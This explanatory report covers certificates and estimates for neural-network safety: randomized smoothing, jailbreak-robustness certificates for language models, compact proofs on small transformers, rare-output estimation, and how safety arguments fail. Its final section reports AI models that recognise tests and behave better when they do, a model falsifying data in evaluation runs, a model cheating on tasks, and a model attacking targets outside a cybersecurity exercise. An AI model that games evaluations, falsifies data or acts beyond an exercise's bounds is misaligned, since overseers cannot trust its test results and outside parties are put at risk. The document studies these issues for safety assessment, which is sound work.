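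R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. (The full theorem also uses the runner-up's probability. This version treats all the other labels as a single rival.)

The formula works because moving the image moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If the noise is large compared with the move, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the label's share of the vote can fall only slightly. The worst case is a network whose label flips at a straight boundary perpendicular to the move. Such a network could exist for any p, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

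For a neural network, p has to be estimated by sampling. Suppose 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label. Then p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Φ⁻¹ of this bound is 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.9.

The certificate therefore relies on both a theorem and a statistical estimate. The theorem is certain, but for each image there is a chance of up to one in 1,000 that p is lower than the estimate implies. If a developer certifies 10,000 images, up to ten certificates could be false on average. The estimate also assumes that the samples are independent, which is safe here because the developer generates the noise but often doubtful when testers sample users' requests.

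Extra sampling increases the certified radius very slowly. A million agreeing copies would raise it from 1.9 to only about 2.2, even if the true radius were infinite. Adding more noise increases it faster but makes the images harder to recognise.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 37% of images at a distance of 1 and 19% at a distance of 2. The classifier certified at a distance of 1 was correct on 57% of unchanged images. They tested 500 images, so the 37% has a margin of error of about 4 points. Certifying each image took 110 seconds. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 24.8% at a distance of 2, which is modest progress for seven years. Smoothing still certifies more than the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues reached at a distance of 1, but their certificates can't be wrong because of unlucky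 sampling and take much less computation.

### Certificates for language models

Certificates for language models usually limit the number of changed characters or words, because text can't change by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. It works against jailbreaks that add a string of odd characters to a request, because such strings often stop working when a few characters change. With 11 copies, the majority resists an attack 98.8% of the time if the attack succeeds on 20% of altered copies on average, but only 25% of the time if it succeeds on 60%.

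*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formally states the certificate for SmoothLLM, which assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its added string have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this is rarely true, and success rates fall gradually as more characters change. That paper instead assumes that the attack still works with some small probability, which it estimates from known attacks. The resulting guarantee covers attacks about as fragile as those, so it may not cover a new one.

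In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide the prompt into a fixed part and a part that an attacker can change. They make copies of the prompt, hide random pieces of the changeable part in each copy, and combine the results. The certificate covers any replacement of up to a stated number of pieces, without needing to assume that attacks are fragile.

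As a simplified example, suppose the changeable part of a prompt has 100 words and each copy shows the model 20 of them. If an attacker replaces three words, 51% of copies contain none of the replacements. A model that refused every copy of the original prompt will therefore still refuse a majority. With four replaced words, only 40% of copies are unaffected, so the guarantee no longer holds. Showing five words per copy would extend the guarantee to 12 replacements, but the model would have to recognise a dangerous request from five words out of 100.

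Cheng and colleagues train the model to cope with missing text. In their tests on Meta's Llama-3, the success rate of one family of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is optimistic because it was measured by running attacks. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) extends certificates to conversations with several turns.

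### Whether small changes are the right specification

Distance is a poor measure of what people would notice. Brightening a whole ImageNet picture by one level out of 255 is invisible, but it moves the picture by a distance of about 1.5 because the picture has 150,528 pixel values. A certificate with a radius of 1 doesn't cover this change, though it does cover changing a single value from its minimum to its maximum.

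More natural specifications exist, but so far they are either very narrow or hard to interpret. One test in the 2026 competition was to check whether a robot's camera could move without changing the label of the object in view. The best verifiers settled 99 of 100 cases, but the movements were only around a hundredth of a millimetre, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Another test covered rewordings of sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turned each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checked a small classifier on every point in a box around those lists. Two verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. But a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, so a counterexample there may be harmless. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced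 the numbers.

With text, small changes can also alter the correct answer. "How do I kill this process?" and "How do I kill this person?" differ by one word. A filter certified against one-word changes to either question has to treat both the same way, so it must get one of them wrong. More generally, a certificate shows that the answer stays the same, not that it is right, so a model that gave dangerous answers to everything could be perfectly robust.

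Verification is more convincing when engineers can specify the right output. The competition included a long-standing set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, so the specification can cover whole regions of possible situations, not just inputs near individual test cases. Three verifiers settled all 186 questions. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for photographs or conversations, so researchers use closeness to a known example as a substitute.

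Certificates can still address a specific concern in a safety case, such as slight tampering with a camera image. If the certified radius around the received image is 0.14, any original within that distance would have got the same label. The developer has to decide whether this guarantee is worth the lost accuracy. ResNet-50 labels about 76% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 57% for the 2-billion-parameter model from Hu and colleagues. Suppose attacks within a distance of 0.14 always fool ResNet-50, while the certified model labels 41% of attacked images correctly. The certified model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers have altered at least 32% of the images. If a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake, the certified model can be the better choice at much lower rates of attack.

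## Proofs and estimates compared on the same small networks

Published proofs and estimates are hard to compare because they usually concern different networks or different quantities. The closest to a direct comparison is work on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. ARC funded a project to prove bounds on the accuracy of such networks, and a visitor to ARC estimated the accuracy of a similar network without a proof.

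### Proving that a network finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

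There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so one valid proof is to run the network on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. With 20 input numbers instead of four, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the networks give more weight, or attention, to larger numbers and then copy the number with the most weight. Raising an input by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so with inputs of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the 40 gets over 200,000 times as much weight as the 30. Cases are harder when the largest inputs are close together. With inputs of 63 and three 62s, the 63 gets only 53% of the weight.

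The "cubic" proof, whose length grows with the cube of the number of possible input values, checks far fewer cases by using the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To show that the network is right on 10, 30, 63, 50, the proof only has to check simpler inputs such as 10, 10, 63, 50 and 30, 30, 63, 50, which contain only one value besides the largest and the last. It also assumes that the numbers come in the worst possible order. The proof needs 4 million times fewer operations than checking every input, but it certifies an accuracy that is 4.6 points too low.

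| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic proof | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Shorter proof that keeps related terms together | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same proof with the terms separated | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| A variant with cruder limits on small errors | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

The last proof covers about 57 of the 17 million inputs. Since random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time, the bound is practically vacuous.

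The gap between 70.2% and 34.9% comes from a single trick, which is to move an effect shared by two parts of the network from one part to the other before taking the worst case of each. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score whenever the largest number is even, and another part subtracts 10 in the same cases. The two effects always cancel, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately has to allow for a net loss of 10. Moving the added 10 into the second part first makes the effects cancel there, so the proof no longer has to allow for that loss.

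Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds for networks that followed the simple attention rule more closely. The strategies also worked on longer inputs. For networks that take 20 numbers, the cubic proof certified an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes, while the true accuracy was about 99.5%.

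### How leftover noise compounds

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, is about 500 times stronger than the next. The rest looks like noise. After they also separated out some smaller patterns, the remaining noise could change the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. Raising an input number by one adds about 7 to its score, so the noise can't give the smaller of two numbers a higher score.

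But finding the 1.85 requires multiplying the four matrices together, which is the work a short proof is supposed to avoid. One shortcut, which still multiplies some of them, gives a limit of 5.7. Applying the same shortcut at every step gives 97, so the proof can't rule out the network confusing numbers up to 13 apart. A method that needs even less computation multiplies the overall sizes of the four matrices and gives 2,732, more than the entire range of scores. In two otherwise similar proofs about this network, replacing the limit of 5.7 with 97 reduced certified accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

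The noise in the four matrices mostly cancels, but Gross and colleagues know of no short argument for why. They suspect that no such argument exists for many networks. This is a serious problem for larger models, which multiply many more matrices. Slides on the project from the Topos Institute (2024) suggest dealing with the noise by fine-tuning the network, sampling or using heuristic arguments. Of these, only fine-tuning would still give a proof.

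Researchers have since proved non-vacuous bounds for small transformers that do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) and related operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to larger models is that people have had to work out each proof by hand. The paper proposes starting each proof from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the first one's internal signals as combinations of a few features shared across layers. But these descriptions become less accurate in deeper layers, and a proof would have to bound the resulting errors. AI can now do much of the proof writing, so these errors may be the more lasting obstacle.

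### Estimating the accuracy instead

Gabriel Wu (2024) estimated how well a similar network picks the largest of ten different numbers in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*. According to ARC, the reasoning roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms that the proof bounds.

For each possible largest number, Wu's method works out from the weights how the attention scores are distributed. It summarises each distribution by ten values, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. To combine two distributions, it treats them as independent, pairs every value of one with every value of the other, and reduces the 100 results to ten again.

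Suppose the method keeps two values per distribution, X is 1 or 3, and Y is 0 or 10. The possible sums are 1, 3, 11 and 13, which the method reduces to 2 and 12. If X is high exactly when Y is high, the only sums are 1 and 13. The average is 7 either way, but the method has underestimated the spread, which also affects later steps in the network.

The calculation took about three seconds. It predicted that the network would give the correct answer an average probability of 99.992%, and the true figure was 99.990%. For the ten-number networks in Gross and colleagues' paper, the cubic proof certified an average accuracy of at least 91.4%, when the true accuracy was about 99.9%. The two results don't measure quite the same thing, because Wu excluded inputs with repeated numbers and scored the probability of the correct answer, not whether the network ranked it first. But these differences could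 hardly explain why the proven bound was 8.5 percentage points below the true accuracy while the estimate was off by only 0.002.

The estimate was less accurate when Wu added random noise to every weight in the network. Over 100 noisy versions, it was too high by about 2.5 points on average, which is over 1,000 times the original error and in the unsafe direction. Summarising each distribution with more than ten values lowered the estimates, so some of the error may have come from using too few. Wu could measure the error only by running each noisy network on 10,000 inputs. The cubic proof might certify much less for such networks, but any bound it certified would still be true.

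Wu's later thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), acknowledges that estimates of this kind often have no provable limit on their error. It gives an example from outside machine learning, an estimate of the number of valid Sudoku grids. If we fill in each of the nine 3-by-3 boxes correctly and then treat the rules for rows and columns as independent, we get an estimate of about 15,000. The true number is far larger, about 7 × 10²¹, because a grid that satisfies some of the rules is more likely to satisfy the others.

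For ordinary accuracy, a plain test does better than either approach. One of the four-number networks would typically make about 8 mistakes on 10,000 random inputs, which would give a 95% confidence binomial lower bound of 99.86% on its accuracy. The test takes more computation than the cubic proof but about 1,700 times less than checking every input. Methods that use a network's internals are more valuable for failures that a test of practical size would never produce.

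### Outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several methods on failures of this kind. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight types of random text, such as strings of English words or Python code ending in a colon. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a given token as the most likely to come next.

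To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. They then picked 256 tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The tested methods could run the model only about 65,536 times, so plain sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero. If a token never appears in that many runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 22,000 for its rate. This bound is valid, but it is 5 to 46,000 times higher than the true rates.

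Importance sampling makes the rare output more common, then corrects the estimate to account for the change. Suppose a model outputs the token only when the text contains a certain word, which one text in a million does. If we put the word in half of the samples, each sample containing it gets a weight of two in a million. The average over all samples is then one in a million, and a few dozen runs are enough to get close to it. The difficulty is finding the word. Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods search for it using gradients, which indicate how changing each input token would affect the target's score. One of them adapts an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

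Wu and Hilton's main white-box method, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on ordinary text, without searching for a trigger, and splits the model's final internal state into two parts. It then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other input, which turns 65,536 real examples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the rare output requires both parts to be unusually high, and each is high for one input in 30,000. The real examples will probably include about two of each, but none with both. The artificial examples will include four or five with both, which gives the correct rate of about one in a billion if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton chose the parts to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence.

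Both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than plain sampling. A simpler white-box method that fitted a bell curve barely improved on plain sampling.

This ranking depends on how they scored the estimates. If p is the true probability and q is the estimate, the penalty was:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often gave zero because it hadn't found a trigger. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer who needed the estimates wouldn't have those true probabilities.

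In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) rescored the methods without the adjustment, using a penalty that stays finite at zero. They also added their own method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many internal states, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, generates new states similar to them, and repeats. If one state in ten is kept in each of nine rounds, the probability is one in a billion.

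When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method had the best score on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu suggest that audits for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that errs on the high side. That is sensible, but a tendency to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound, and the method might not overestimate on the next model. Their own method gave some estimates that were far too low on strings of hexadecimal digits, because it drew new states from a fitted distribution with the wrong tails.

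All these experiments are much simpler than the problem that motivates them. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out, whereas dangerous behaviour usually involves long outputs or a series of actions. They also drew each input token independently, but tokens in real text depend on each other.

The researchers remain interested in white-box methods because importance sampling works only as well as its search for triggers. No practical search could find an input with a particular cryptographic hash, for example, but treating the hash as random still gives a good estimate of how often it appears.

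### Cumulant propagation on wide random networks

ARC's clearest success against sampling came in May 2026, on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are plain networks with no attention. They estimated each network's average output over random inputs without running the network.

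Their method, cumulant propagation, calculates how the signals in each layer are distributed. In a wide layer, each unit adds up hundreds of weakly related signals, so the total nearly follows a bell curve. If a ReLU unit's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The next layer takes weighted sums of such outputs, so the average of each sum is the weighted sum of the average outputs. The spread of each sum also depends on how the outputs vary together.

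Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones describe how much each signal varies and how pairs of signals vary together. Cumulants of third order and above measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates cumulants layer by layer up to a chosen order K and ignores most of those of higher order.

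In a network with n units per layer, the squared error of cumulant propagation to order K shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. At a width of 256, each extra order should therefore reduce the squared error about 256-fold, but it also increases the work about 256-fold, which is the same trade-off as sampling. Cumulant propagation becomes more efficient than sampling by storing the cumulants of third order and above more compactly, which makes the calculation faster by a factor of roughly n. For a small enough target squared error ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε².

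Wu and colleagues proved this for any fixed number of layers and for polynomial activation functions. They tested it on ReLU networks, which the proof doesn't cover. On networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions needed around 1,000 times fewer operations than sampling to reach the same error. With four hidden layers, they usually needed 10 to 100 times fewer, and sometimes the reduction was larger.

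The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of four-layer networks to output 1 if a signal exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of exceeding the threshold. They ran cumulant propagation with about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000, which is 100 times below what 5,695 samples can detect. Plain sampling would need about 6 million runs to be as accurate. Cumulant propagation continued to outperform the alternatives they tried until the probabilities were nearly 100 times smaller still.

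Cumulant propagation loses its advantage in deeper networks. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling at the highest order Wu and colleagues tested, though the theory implies that it would outperform sampling again if the layers were wide enough. Nobody knows how to match sampling when the number of layers grows along with the width. The method is also often slower in practice despite using fewer operations, because a small fraction of them take most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

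The theorem combines the two approaches by proving a limit on the error of an estimate. The limit applies to the average error over all random settings of the weights, so the error on an individual network could be much larger. The theorem also describes how the error behaves as the width grows, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the theorem guarantees nothing at any particular width.

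The most important gap is that these networks are untrained. Random weights produce signals that roughly follow a bell curve, but training can create specific relationships among many units, and these may matter far more than the low-order cumulants. ARC plans to track such structure during training. It compares the result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

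In an early experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less accurate once the weights are no longer random. Gabriel Wu's thesis reports a better result for a different estimator. On a simple task, training small networks to maximise their estimated accuracy often worked better than the standard method.

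### A contest to beat sampling

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the problem to outsiders through the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants receive the weights of a random ReLU network and a fixed computing budget, and must predict the average output of each hidden unit. They may use any method, including sampling, according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*.

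Another way to beat plain sampling is to spread the inputs more evenly than random draws would. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), an entry in the first prize round, does this with a mathematical construction and runs every network on the same set of inputs. It scored 4.2 times better than the sampling reference on 50 networks. This gain is in line with Wu and colleagues' tests, in which a standard method of spreading inputs evenly reduced the error by a factor of 1 to 10.

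ARC set aside $10,000 in the first round and $20,000 in the second for the best new idea. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, fine-tuned constants or careful optimisation of the code.

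## How guarantees and estimates fail when their assumptions are false

The comparison of proofs and estimates used small networks, which could be run to find the right answer. Nobody can measure the probability of a one-in-a-billion catastrophe that way, so the figure has to come from an argument, which may contain a mistake that no one has noticed.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the risk if the argument is right. The overall risk is:

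(risk if the argument is right × chance that it is right) + (risk if it is wrong × chance that it is wrong)

Suppose we have an argument that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. We think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, to the total chance of catastrophe. The possibility that the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion, so the total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the argument's figure.

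Replacing the estimate with a proof that the catastrophe is impossible changes the first term from one in a billion to zero, but the total is still about one in 100,000 unless the proof is also less likely to be flawed. Making the estimate smaller doesn't help either. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had analysed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster. If the argument for that figure is just as likely to be flawed, it is no more reassuring than one in a billion.

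A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the argument implies, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion. If an argument implies a risk of 10%, a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw hardly matters.

The one in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the 1% risk given a flaw are both guesses, and Ord and colleagues admit that the second is especially hard to estimate. Bishop and colleagues' formula, x + y − xy, avoids the second guess by assuming that a flawed argument means certain failure. In this example, it gives a limit of one in 1,000, which is 100 times higher than the estimate but still depends on the assessor's guess at the chance of a flaw.

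That chance is probably not tiny. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. The argument used around 30 steps to put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times that limit. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two researchers found a gap in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected limit was even lower,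 so the flaw had not hidden a danger.

Ord and colleagues divide flaws in an argument into errors of calculation, inadequate models and inadequate theories. Checking a proof by computer can almost eliminate calculation errors, but not the other two. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, released 15 megatons of energy, although its designers had predicted 4 to 8. They had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so a machine-checked calculation from the same model would have been just as wrong.

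Adding a second argument can help more than getting a smaller number from the first. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total risk in the example then falls to about one in 90 million. But if, when one argument is flawed, the other has a 10% chance of being flawed, the total is about one in a million. The independence of the arguments needs evidence, as does the independence of ARC's three one-in-a-million conditions.

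### Bugs in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems that came with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers store copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. Such systems are notoriously hard to get right. In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

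| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| The code connecting the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 |
| The tools used for verification | 3 |
| The specifications | 2 |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

In one system, the connecting code assumed that a single read from the network would return a whole request, so the server crashed when only part of one arrived. Another system's proof assumed that the network never delivered duplicate messages, but the system accepted them, so an old value could overwrite a newer one. In a third case, a client could hide an extra command inside a record's name, causing the server to answer later requests incorrectly. Two of the bugs in the tools could make them approve incorrect programs.

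These bugs don't contradict the proofs, which assumed conditions that the real systems didn't meet. The lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive, because Fonseca and colleagues found many in the records of mature systems that had no proofs. But all three verified systems had other bugs, so a one in 1,000 chance of a false assumption would have been far too optimistic for them. They were research prototypes, and three is a small sample, so the rate of false assumptions could be much lower for a mature system like seL4.

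Certificates for neural networks can fail in the same way. Researchers have found inputs that change a network's answer even though a verifier had certified that none existed, because the verifier didn't account for how the computer rounds numbers.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a standard example of a bad estimate. After Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one Shuttle.

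NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million under the managers' estimate and 39% under the engineers' estimate.

The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger could not have supported the managers' figure of one in 100,000. By the rule of three's reasoning, 24 flights without a loss give an upper limit of about 12% per flight, with 95% confidence. To support one in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. The 12% limit is loose, but it was much closer to the truth than the managers' figure. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of experience to reconstruct the risk of earlier flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports the result for the first flight as one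 in 12, or about 8%. Even the engineers' figure was about eight times too low for that flight. Hamlin found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because its main causes only became apparent after accidents. At one in 12, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 12%, so NASA had been lucky, but not extraordinarily so.

Officials had also misread warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut to a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the design had failed. The formula for predicting erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some measurements were twice what it predicted. The officials treated each safe flight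 as evidence that the next would be safe, much as the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case relied on the aircraft's 30 years of flying.

Better analysis would have reduced the error but not eliminated it. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed risk analysis would have found at the time. Most of the difference came from dangers that the two accidents later revealed.

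They report a similar pattern for nuclear power. A major American study in the 1970s predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. There have been three in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate. By their count, only the Fukushima accident came from a kind of risk the study had covered. One core melt in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction, so the estimate was about right for the risks it included but left out others that turned out to be more common.

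Benjamin and colleagues suggest using such ratios to set a safety margin for unknown risks. Among the early rockets they examined, the ratio ranged from about 1, for a rocket built from proven parts, to 10. A tenfold margin is reasonable for a claimed risk of one in 100, but this record doesn't support using it for a claimed risk of one in a billion. In the worked example, the right correction was a factor of 10,000 because the claimed risk was much smaller than the chance of a flaw.

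Estimates of how well image classifiers resist attack have often been too optimistic as well.

### Models that recognise tests

AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model then behaves differently, its test results no longer represent its behaviour in normal use.

There are two main ways to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. One is to check whether the reasoning it writes before answering contains remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this for OpenAI's models. The results appear in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* and in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on that model's capabilities and safety. The other way is to look for signs of recognition in the model's internal signals, as Anthropic does for its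 Claude models. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses its results for later models.

| Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Samples whose written reasoning recognised an alignment test | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | Samples whose written reasoning recognised a test | 27.7% |
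| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at the same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Test transcripts with internal signs that the model suspected a test | About 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Test transcripts where internal signs of recognition were connected to a choice the model made | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from different tests and methods, so they aren't comparable. But recognition rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, and from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Mythos 5.2.

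In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. By the binomial formula, the 95% upper limit on Astra's falsification rate is about 0.26%. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, because the testing period was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

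How much test recognition could distort a result depends on how often the model recognises a test without saying so. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and the tests it doesn't recognise are representative of normal use. If it recognises 41% of tests, its true failure rate is about 1.7 times the measured rate (1/(1 − 0.41)), which a developer could easily allow for. But if it recognises 99.9% of tests and mentions this in only 41% of tests, the true rate is 1,000 times the measured rate.

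Some evidence suggests that models can recognize a test without saying so. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, 6.8% of the model's turns showed internal signs of recognition, but the model mentioned being tested in only about one in 23 of those turns. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Given one test prompt and one ordinary user's prompt, a simple classifier using each model's internal signals could tell which was the test more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of the answers to test prompts gave no hint of recognition, and the classifier's score poorly predicted which answers did. The classifier's accuracy is limited evidence of recognition, because test prompts also differ from ordinary ones in topic and style. A model can represent those differences without concluding that it is in a test or acting on them.

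How recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less well understood than the recognition itself. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no indication of the direction or size of this change in Mythos 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. In the experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, the model had an opportunity to cheat on a task. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

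A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, such as open-source projects. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the results overstate the danger. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

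More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had GPT-6 Astra redo the final step with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed that it recognised the test in 9.6% of these runs. A judge model that compared each run with the original picked Astra's as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. The improvement therefore isn't explained by runs where a model mentioned being tested, though Astra recognising tests without mentioning it could still explain it.

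A model's ability to recognise tests makes both parts of the second term in the argument-failure formula larger. It is a likely reason for a test-based argument to be wrong. If the argument is wrong because the model behaves well only in tests, the risk is probably much higher than 1%, since a model with dangerous aims would behave that way. More tests of the same kind don't provide an independent argument, because the model may recognise those too.

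A proof that covers every possible output, like the one about the hospital's tank, doesn't have this problem, and ARC hopes that mechanistic estimates will avoid it too. Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that someone who understood why a model gives accurate answers in training could predict when it would stop, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. No one can yet explain a large model well enough to do this.

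### Which failures people can see in advance

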